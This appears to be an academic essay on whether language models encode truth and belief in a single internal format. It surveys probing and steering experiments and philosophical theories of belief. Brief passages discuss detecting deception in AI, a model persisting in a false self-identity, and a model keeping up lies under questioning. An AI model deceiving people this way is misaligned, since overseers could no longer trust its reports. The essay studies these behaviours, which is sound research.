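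Classifying well and steering well are different properties. Suppose a model records its verdict on each statement twice, in two coordinates of the activation, and later layers read only the first. A probe on the second coordinate classifies perfectly, but pushing the activation along that coordinate changes nothing. The reverse can also happen. If later layers read a third coordinate that is constant across ordinary statements, no probe will learn it, yet pushing it will change the output. In general, if later layers read the activation $h$ through a vector $u$, steering by $\alpha d$ changes what they read by

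$$u\cdot(h+\alpha d) - u\cdot h = \alpha\,(u\cdot d),$$

which doesn't depend on how well $d$ classifies. Removing a direction has its own pitfall: if later layers read both copies of the verdict, removing one may leave the output unchanged even though the model uses it.

The right effect of changing a belief depends on the task, unlike that of changing a noun from plural to singular, so the test needs a task in which the belief determines the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model for the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75. Pushing the model's activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards false should make it recommend the $75 player.

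Asking the model for a verdict of "TRUE" or "FALSE" is simpler, but the intervention may only make the model more likely to output one of those words. The record-player test avoids this problem because neither answer is a verdict on the edited statement.

### Steering verdicts on simple statements

Marks and Tegmark ran the simpler test on LLaMA-2 in 2023. They gave the model two labelled examples and then a statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:". They added a truth direction to the model's activations over the end of false statements, or subtracted it over the end of true ones. They did not directly edit the activations at the end of the prompt, where the answer was about to appear.

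Let $D_T$ and $D_F$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ for true and false statements, and $D_F'$ the average for false statements after the intervention. The effect is

$$\frac{D_F' - D_F}{D_T - D_F}.$$

The score is 0 if the intervention does nothing and 1 if the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The calculation is analogous for interventions meant to make the model label true statements false.

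| Training data for the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
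| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The directions derived from statements about cities and number comparisons changed the model's verdicts on statements about Spanish words, even though none of the directions came from such statements. This is some evidence that the model uses a common signal in the three domains. Successful classification alone could not show that the model uses such a signal.

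The last row weakens that evidence. The direction derived from likely and unlikely text classified truth poorly but steered the model about as well as some truth directions. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because true Spanish vocabulary statements are also the more probable ones. Repeating the intervention on negated vocabulary statements, where the true statements are not generally the more probable ones, would show whether the model was responding to truth or probability.

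Marks and Tegmark conclude that difference of means finds directions more involved in the model's output than logistic regression does. Part of the contrast may come from the size of the push, however. They scaled each direction so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one by the probe's own score. If $\delta$ is the average true activation minus the average false one, and $w$ is the probe's weight vector, the vector they added is

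$$\theta = \frac{w\cdot\delta}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

This is the component of $\delta$ along $w$. For difference of means, it is all of $\delta$, but if logistic regression gives a $w$ 60 degrees from $\delta$, the component is half as long as $\delta$.

The size of the push may also explain a result they found surprising. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probe more accurate but cut its effect from 0.71 to 0.26. True and false statements of the two kinds separate in opposite directions in this model, so averaging largely cancels their differences and leaves a short vector. In the 70-billion-parameter model, where both kinds separate along a common direction, the effect hardly changed.

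### A general direction that lowers accuracy

Ying and colleagues compared a general truth direction, from a probe trained on many domains, with 14 domain-specific ones, each fitted after removing the general directions. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. For each question $q$, they paired the right answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer $a^-$ of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

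$$\text{gap}(q) = \log P(a^+ \mid q) - \log P(a^- \mid q).$$

They then added a fixed multiple of one direction to the output of layer 15's neural network and measured the gap again. The domain-specific directions raised it by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the right answer had been ten times as probable as the wrong one, the average domain-specific change would make it about 10.5 times as probable, and the general direction would make it about 9.3 times as probable.

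The effects were larger where the model was already confident. On the 10% of questions where it most favoured the right answer, the domain-specific directions raised the gap by about 0.10 and the general one lowered it by about 0.11. Steering had almost no effect where the model favoured the wrong answer. The directions that helped did so by lowering the probability of the wrong answer rather than raising that of the right one.

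One of the two explanations Ying and colleagues offer for the general direction's failure is that the direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, because its training data included cases where the model gave in to a user. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the gap even more, which supports this explanation. Refitting the general direction without the sycophancy data would test it directly.

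The second is that the general direction is only a sum of domain-specific ones, and the model uses only those. This doesn't explain the result by itself. For small pushes, the effect of a sum should be roughly the sum of the effects, so a sum of mostly helpful directions should also help, unless a harmful one such as sycophancy dominates. The general direction also can't be a sum of the 14 directions in the experiment, because the procedure makes it orthogonal to all of them. It could still be a sum of other domain-specific directions, which the procedure had removed along with it.

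The results also don't show that the model uses a separate truth signal for each domain. Each of the 14 directions worked as a classifier mainly in its own domain, but most of them helped on the same set of factual questions, so their influence was wider.

This test could also miss a direction that represents the model's beliefs. The intervention adds the same vector at every token, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the vector means "this is true", it supports both answers equally and might have little effect on the gap. Changing the activation for one claim, as in the record-player example, would be a better test.

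Ying and colleagues describe their effects as modest, with changes in the model's confidence but no reliable change in its answers. They tested one small model at one layer on one set of questions, and the result is a reason to doubt that this general direction helps the model recall facts. It is weak evidence against a shared signal because the probe may have mixed that signal with something harmful, as may a probe that fails to transfer.

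### Taking back a wrong answer

A model asked to name a politician born in New York City may answer "Hillary Clinton", even though it gives her correct birthplace when asked separately. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied when models retract such answers without prompting. They used questions about people's birthplaces, professions and parents, and kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately.

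The three models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, rarely retracted their wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct retracted 26% of its wrong answers to the questions about birthplaces and professions, and 15% of its wrong answers to the ones about parents. The other two models retracted fewer.

Yang and Jia trained linear probes on right and wrong answers from three other question sets and applied them to the activations just after each model's answer. The probes predicted poorly whether the answer was right, but they predicted much better whether the model would retract it. When the probe marked a wrong answer as true, the model usually did not retract it. The probes also predicted retraction much better than measures of the model's uncertainty did.

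This is what we would want from a belief probe. A probe that tracked correctness perfectly would have marked "Hillary Clinton" as wrong even while the model was treating it as right. On a test scored by correctness, the belief probe's failure to mark it wrong would have looked like poor transfer.

Yang and Jia tested whether the model uses this signal by moving the activation at the answer's last token towards "right" or "wrong", using a difference of means from the same three question sets. Moving it towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, and moving it towards "right" brought retractions close to zero.

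Part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing after its answer. Llama normally stopped after 74% of its answers about birthplaces and professions. It almost never stopped there after a push towards "wrong" and almost always did after a push towards "right". To remove this factor, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after each answer, which forced the model to continue. The table gives the results for Llama on the same questions.

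| Intervention | Wrong answers retracted | Share of retracted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 83% |
| Push towards "wrong" | 97% | 50% |
| Push towards "right" | 32% | 98% |
| Attention weights from the "wrong" run only | 59% | 77% |
| Attention values from the "wrong" run only | 98% | 51% |

When the intervention pushed the model towards "wrong", half of the answers that the model retracted were right. The intervention therefore made the model treat right answers as wrong too, as it should if it changes the model's beliefs, rather than only helping it detect its mistakes.

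The last two rows come from patching. The attention weights determine how much the answer's last token takes from the answer's tokens, and the attention values are the information that later tokens can take from that last token. Patching in only the values reproduced the whole effect on these questions. On the questions about parents, it raised retraction of wrong answers from 14% to 56%, while the full intervention raised it to 82%. The push therefore works mainly by changing the information available from the answer's last token, rather than by making that token attend more to the answer.

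The same direction still affected retraction after training. Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama to say whether its answers were correct, which raised retraction of wrong answers from 26% to 85%. The original probes then tracked correctness better, and steering with the original vectors still raised retraction of wrong answers to 100% or lowered it to 28%. Fine-tuning seems to have made the existing signal more accurate instead of creating a new one.

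This gives some support to a single representation, because the direction came from trivia and science questions and still controlled retraction of answers about people's lives. In a further experiment, pushing Llama towards "wrong" at the point of a mistake in a maths problem led it to the right final answer in 20% of cases. This is the most interesting evidence for a single representation, because probes have often failed to transfer between general knowledge and maths. But the experiment tested only one model, the success rate was modest, and a direction that meant "reconsider" could have had the same effect.

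The retraction results face a similar objection. Yang and Jia call the signal a momentary belief, but it might be closer to a commitment to what the model has just written. Applying the same probes to the plain statement "Hillary Clinton was born in New York City" would help test this. If the probes marked the statement as false but marked the model's own answer making the same claim as right, the model would be treating the claim differently in the two contexts.

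That would not necessarily mean that the model uses two codes. A person who names Clinton in a hurry may not think about where Clinton was born until someone asks. That person has one kind of belief but has failed to connect two pieces of knowledge. Such a failure is evidence against the coherence of the model's beliefs more than against their uniformity.

### One number behind many answers

Researchers can also look for a single belief without starting from truth probes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests whether a single number can predict a model's answers to different forms of a question about the same uncertain fact, such as whether a particular patient has chronic kidney disease. Sixteen prompts asked for a probability, a rating, a decision about testing, or a decision under stated odds or costs.

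The analysis assigns each case a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the chance of "yes" is

$$\operatorname{logit} P(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(x) = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$. A higher $z$ must always make "yes" more likely, but each prompt can have its own threshold. The study estimated $z$ for new cases from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

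For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of outcomes correctly about 80% to 95% of the time across all three domains. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to wording. Suppose missing a case of disease is twice as bad as ordering a needless test. Someone minimizing expected harm should order the test whenever the probability of disease is above one third. A bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise has the same threshold. Yet weaker models often used a higher threshold when the decision was framed as a bet. Such a model can look inconsistent while still relying on one underlying estimate, much as a truth probe can rank statements perfectly but put the threshold in the wrong place.

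For the strongest models, a rule fitted on two domains and two ways of framing the decision also predicted decisions in the third domain under the third framing. This suggests that these models turn degrees of belief into decisions in much the same way across domains, as one would expect if later stages of processing used those beliefs as one kind of information.

However, the results don't show whether the model represents all its beliefs in the same way. All 16 prompts about a case concern the same fact, so a model could store beliefs about kidney disease and about the game Werewolf in unrelated forms and still give consistent answers within each case. Each prompt also includes the full case, so the model might compute a similar estimate anew each time rather than read one from a common store.

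The probability a model gives also depends on the reasoning that precedes it, not only on the model's weights. When two of the models reasoned through the same case several times, about half of the variation in the probabilities they gave came from differences in their reasoning. A probe could therefore give different readings for the same claim because the model had reached different conclusions, even if it represented truth the same way each time.

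Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, found less unity in how models reason about other people's beliefs. They tested 12 models on Moore's paradox, which arises in sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves may be true, but asserting them together is absurd because asserting something normally implies believing it. The models mostly recognized the oddity and accepted such sentences much more often when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet.

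Zheng and colleagues then asked each model what a speaker might say in various situations and, separately, what situation a speaker might be in, given what she had said. Suppose someone has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most of the models answered that she would say it was not safe, and would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe that". But when told that someone had said the quoted sentence, they often answered that she might be in that situation. Such mismatches were more common when the models reasoned before answering, and in many reasoning traces the model named Moore and applied a remembered rule.

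Most of these models therefore do not derive both judgements from one account of how belief relates to speech. This is weak evidence about how they store their own beliefs, since every question was about someone else's. But it shows that a model can give sensible answers about belief without using a single procedure for all of them.

### Storing a value and choosing whose it is

Testing whether different kinds of claim share an internal code requires looking at the activations again. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They then asked them to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

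The researchers searched the model's activations for a small set of directions, which they call a slot, that holds the cup's colour. A slot controls the answer if copying its part of the activation from a prompt about a red cup into one about a blue cup changes the answer from "blue" to "red". A slot found using only questions about what colour Anna thinks the cup is also controlled answers about the cup's real colour. Across models from three families, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, the slot's effect on answers about the real colour was 87% to 95% as large as its effect on answers about Anna's belief.

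The slot also held beliefs that the model had to infer. For example, if Anna saw someone paint the cup blue but missed a later coat of red, the model has to work out that she thinks it is blue. In the base models, directions found using one kind of belief, stated or inferred, had 74% to 97% of their full effect on the other kind. These models therefore represented stated and inferred beliefs in largely the same form.

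Steele and colleagues found a second set of directions, at the last token of the question, that selects whether the model reports the cup's real colour or the one Anna believes it to be. They call this set a router. When they copied it from a text about a different object in a different colour, the answer switched between the cup's real colour and the one Anna believed in, and never became the colour from the other text. The routers for belief and reality were nearly orthogonal, and neither worked well in place of the other.

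Removing the routers showed that the models use them in ordinary processing. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router cut correct answers about Anna's belief from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router cut correct answers about the real colour from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions instead had almost no effect.

A linear probe on the colour word classified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality, at every layer tested from 1 to 28. But the slot that controls the answer does not distinguish the two. A researcher who relied on the probe would have been wrong about where the model separates belief from reality, even though the information the probe found at that token was real.

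The slot is evidence that a model can store what is true and what someone thinks is true in the same format. It is not a belief representation, because it represents "blue" the same way whether or not the cup is blue. The reality router is closer to what researchers should look for when searching for belief, but the experiments covered only what a short text says about colours and materials, not what the model itself takes to be true. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of this amounts to belief.

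If models play characters in a similar way, a long conversation could change whose view the model reports without changing the stored facts. That would fit Lampinen and colleagues' finding that probe readings changed with the current speaker in a debate. One could test this by copying the reality router from a text about a cup into a conversation where the model is playing a believer in chakras. If the model then answered questions about chakras factually, the same mechanism would select the truth in both cases.

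## Whether belief requires a single representation

Suppose better probes showed that a model represents the truth of statements about geography along one direction and the truth of sums along an unrelated one, and that its later layers use both. The model would then have no single belief representation. Whether it would still have beliefs depends on what a belief is, and most philosophical theories of belief do not require a single representation.

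### Beliefs as stored representations

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right causal role. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes three conditions that the philosopher Jerry Fodor set in 1987 for a psychological theory to count as positing beliefs and desires. The states it posits must have content that the world can match or fail to match, they must have causal powers, and the generalizations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. For example, someone who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge will tend to go to the fridge.

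None of these conditions specifies a format. Suppose one of a company's offices stamps paid invoices in red and another moves them to a separate drawer. An auditor who looks only for red stamps will conclude that the second office has paid nothing. But an invoice counts as paid because the company has sent the money and won't send it again, however the office records this. Similarly, two truth codes could both mark beliefs if the model reasons and answers the same way from claims marked in either.

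Fodor's third condition gives some reason to doubt that a model with several codes has beliefs, because people normally combine what they believe about different subjects. To work out how long a train averaging 100 kilometres an hour takes to reach a town 200 kilometres away, a model needs a fact about the town and the result of a division. If its later layers could not combine a verdict in the geography code with one in the arithmetic code, it might get both right and still fail to answer. But the condition doesn't require a single code, because the later layers could convert one code into the other or read both.

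A stricter view, psychofunctionalism, defines belief by its role in an empirical theory of human cognition. If human beliefs turned out to share one format, and this was essential to their role, a model that used several formats might not count as having beliefs. Some philosophers object that the view is chauvinistic, since it could deny beliefs to any creature whose mind works differently from ours.

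Beliefs might also share a single format outside the model's activations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, which combine a language model with software that keeps a file of notes. In a simulated town called Smallville, each agent records its observations as English sentences, and the software feeds the important ones back to the model to plan the agent's next day. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these sentences meet Fodor's conditions. If they are right, all the beliefs in an agent's file share one format, even if the model that reads the file encodes truth in several ways.

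### Beliefs as patterns of behaviour and experience

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern in what someone would do, think and feel. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) gives the example of believing there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this will tend to say so if asked, look there when she wants a beer, infer that the fridge isn't empty and feel surprised if she finds no beer. No single disposition is essential. For example, someone stingy with her beer may deny having any and still believe it is there.

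On this account, internal architecture matters only because it supports the pattern. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* (2025), Schwitzgebel imagines an alien whose architecture is as different from ours as possible, but who recoils from plaid dungarees, won't buy them and thinks less of anyone who wears them. He would say the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016) makes the same argument about a human who acts and feels like a believer in every situation but lacks the usual architecture.

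By the same argument, a creature built just like us but without any of these dispositions would not have the belief. So even a truth direction that worked perfectly in every domain would not give a model beliefs if its answers and inferences didn't fit those beliefs.

Having several codes would therefore matter only if it disrupted the pattern of dispositions. Schwitzgebel describes Ellen, a student of Spanish who sincerely says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet correctly uses "anarquista" as masculine when talking about a man. She would confidently assert the rule in some situations and speak as if it were false in others, which is different from being 60% confident in it. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes, because there is no "internal chalkboard" on which the belief might be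 written.

Similarly, some models named Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City but gave her correct birthplace when asked separately. A representationalist could look inside such a model for a stored belief about where Clinton was born. For a dispositionalist, a probe might explain why the model's answers conflict, but it could not show which answer the model really believed.

Conscious experience is part of the pattern for Schwitzgebel, so he thinks that a language model without it would at best be an in-between case. He therefore proposes a second concept, belief*, which leaves consciousness out. A model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it does the following:

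- consistently says so when asked, and often when the fact is relevant to something else it is writing
- rarely denies it or claims not to know
- commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it when they matter to what it is writing
- keeps to it unless it receives contrary evidence

None of these conditions concerns how the model encodes truth. When Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025 which element is two places to the right of manganese, it answered iron, then listed the elements in an order that made the answer cobalt. He concluded that models of the time probably lacked beliefs* about such matters, although they did well on common knowledge such as the capital of France. Both judgments would be the same whether the models had one truth code or several.

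One objection to Schwitzgebel's account is that beliefs should explain behaviour, and a pattern in behaviour seems unable to explain that same behaviour. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) contrasts his account with "deep" accounts, which identify a belief with whatever causes the pattern. Schwitzgebel answers the objection by arguing that dispositions can explain things too, as when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile.

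Glass and biscuits are both fragile, but for different physical reasons, so someone who has learned why glass breaks still has to find out why biscuits do. Similarly, if a model encodes truth in several ways, "the model believed it" could remain a good explanation in every domain, but how the belief produces the answer might differ between domains.

### Beliefs as the best interpretation

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held that an agent has the beliefs that the best interpretation of its behaviour ascribes to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Dennett's view that if treating a system as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well, the system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Davidson thought a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes. He did require an agent's beliefs to be mostly true and to fit together, but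 this restricts only what the agent believes, not how it stores those beliefs.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt Dennett's approach. They say an explicit representation of a claim might be enough for belief, but they don't think it is necessary. They use a chess program to show how a regular pattern can lack a common internal cause. The program often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another behind it. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, yet the program may have no internal feature for them, because it finds each one through a new search of the possible moves.

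They doubt that language models work in exactly this way, and their point is about deception. But if the same were true of belief, a model's answers could fit a stable set of beliefs without there being any truth code for a probe to find. Interpretationism is therefore compatible with a model having several truth codes, or even none.

This approach is hard to apply to language models. Smith and colleagues point out that we interpret an agent by relating its beliefs, desires and actions, so that knowing two lets us predict the third. We know roughly what animals want, so we can infer from a dog's movements where it thinks the food is. We know much less about what, if anything, a language model wants. A chatbot also does little except produce text, so when it contradicts itself, it may take no action that shows which statement it believes.

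Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim by ordinary questioning. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. When Gemini played characters from a set of honesty tests, it also nearly always dropped them once the researchers told it to stop role-playing. They suggest that the first instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself, but the role-playing instructions did not. Even if a probe marked "I am Qwen" as true both when Gemini was told it was Qwen and when it was told to pretend, an interpretationist could still treat the first as a belief and the second as a performance, because Gemini behaves differently when someone challenges it.

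Some questions about belief may have no definite answer. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at work and says that he left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket. A truth probe applied to a language model in a similar position would still give each statement a score. If two probes disagreed about the coat pocket, this would not show that the model had two conflicting beliefs, because it might have no belief about the pocket.

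### One mind with several views

Philosophers already have an account of how one mind can hold several bodies of belief. In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis says he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. The first two beliefs implied an angle of at least 50 degrees between the street and the railway, but the third allowed at most 20.

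Lewis says that he never believed all three claims together. His beliefs formed overlapping fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. One contained the claim about the street, another contained the claim about the railway, and both contained the claim that the street and railway were parallel. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that the street and railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest. Robert Stalnaker and Andy Egan have also defended the idea that a mind can be fragmented in this way.

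A model with one truth code for geography and another for arithmetic looks fragmented in that each code operates only in some situations, as Lewis's fragments do. But the codes may differ only in format, while Lewis's fragments differ in content, giving conflicting pictures of the same streets. If someone keeps a notebook about geography in English and one about arithmetic in French, a reader who knows only English can't use the second, but the two may never contradict each other. Two notebooks in English could still give different directions for Nassau Street. Lewis leaves open whether fragments arise from how a mind stores its beliefs or from how it uses them, so fragmentation doesn't require more than one format.

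When a probe trained on cities fails on sums, the failure is not evidence of fragmentation in Lewis's sense, because the two datasets have no claims in common on which the model could hold conflicting views. To detect conflicting content, researchers would have to test the same claim in different settings, without adding evidence, and compare the results. They could use "France has more people than Belgium", which concerns both countries and numbers. If the model treated it as true in a conversation about Europe and as false in a list of numerical comparisons, the model would have conflicting views about population, and perhaps also two codes for truth.

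The wrong answers about Clinton may be a case of conflicting content in the same format. The model uses one body of information when it lists politicians from New York and another when it answers a question about Clinton. It could use the same truth direction for both.

How we should report such a model's beliefs is partly a matter of choice. Lewis counts a claim as someone's belief if it belongs to at least one fragment, but he accepts that we could require it to belong to every fragment. His standard implies that the model believes both that Clinton was born in New York and that she was born in Chicago, while the stricter one implies that it believes neither.

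Lewis's account also affects what we can learn from sentences that combine domains. He believed each of his three claims but not their conjunction. So a model that accepts "Paris is in France" and "Seven is larger than two" separately, but rejects the two joined by "and", might still believe both and have failed to combine them, whether because they are in different formats or for some other reason.

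### The case for requiring uniformity

These theories allow for several codes, so requiring one decoding rule for every domain needs a justification. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that behavioural evidence about models is scarce, but that researchers have far better access to a model's internals than to a human brain. Researchers can read every activation, change any of them and restart the model with no memory of the previous conversation. It makes sense to look for beliefs in the internals, where the evidence is best, and to look for a kind of representation that people can read.

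Truth probes are also meant to have practical uses. For example, a company that uses a model to interview job applicants may want to check whether an applicant's race or gender influenced the model's recommendation to reject them, even if the model gave respectable reasons. A probe could help only if its decoding rule, learned on other topics, also worked on this one.

Their argument that behavioural evidence is scarce has weakened. They wrote in 2024 that language models don't engage in long-term planning, but many models now work as agents that carry out long tasks. Smith and colleagues suggest studying such agents because their actions may contradict what they say. But behaviour is still poor evidence when a model may be deceiving people, because a model that is keeping up a lie may only answer further questions with more lies.

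The more basic objection is that failing a requirement we chose for convenience cannot show that a system lacks beliefs. Doctors often check for a heartbeat at the wrist because it is easy to reach, but a patient whose blocked artery stops the pulse there still has a heartbeat.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept much of this and acknowledge that uniformity departs from some popular accounts of belief. But their account excludes any representation that people can't easily interpret or measure, even if it plays the role of belief inside the model. They think attributing beliefs to the model would be unhelpful, or at least much less helpful, if no representation met their conditions.

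Whether it helps to attribute beliefs to a model depends on the purpose. It may be very useful for predicting what the model will say or do, even if the model encodes truth in ten different ways. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* attributed beliefs successfully without looking at activations. Uniformity is a good requirement for a detector that has to read beliefs on new subjects, but it is not a good test of whether the model has beliefs at all.

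### What several codes would refute

The theories disagree less about separate codes than about what would follow if those codes didn't work together. In the table, codes work together if the model can combine verdicts from different domains and doesn't contradict itself.

| Theory | If the codes work together, they refute | If the codes produce frequent conflicts, they also refute |
|---|---|---|
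| Representationalism (Fodor) | The hypothesis that the model marks all its beliefs in the same way | The claim that the model has beliefs, if everyday psychology is no longer largely true of its states |
| Psychofunctionalism | The claim that the model has beliefs, but only if a shared format is essential to human belief | The claim that the model has beliefs, if such conflicts would prevent its states from playing the human role |
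| Dispositionalism (Schwitzgebel) | Nothing about belief | The claim that the model fully believes the statements in question, which become in-between cases |
| Interpretationism (Davidson, Dennett) | Nothing about belief | The claim that there is one definite set of beliefs to ascribe, or any at all if the conflicts are everywhere |
| Herrmann and Levinstein's account | The claim that the model has a single belief-like representation, unless one rule predicts which code applies | The claim that its codes are coherent enough to be belief-like |

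Fragmentation qualifies the last column, because a person can contradict herself about Nassau Street and still have beliefs about it. Representationalists and interpretationists can both say that she has two bodies of belief, each coherent enough to guide her in different situations. They could say the same of a model that consistently relied on one view in one kind of conversation and another view elsewhere. But if the model's verdicts changed unpredictably with small changes in wording, there would be no stable bodies of belief to attribute to it.
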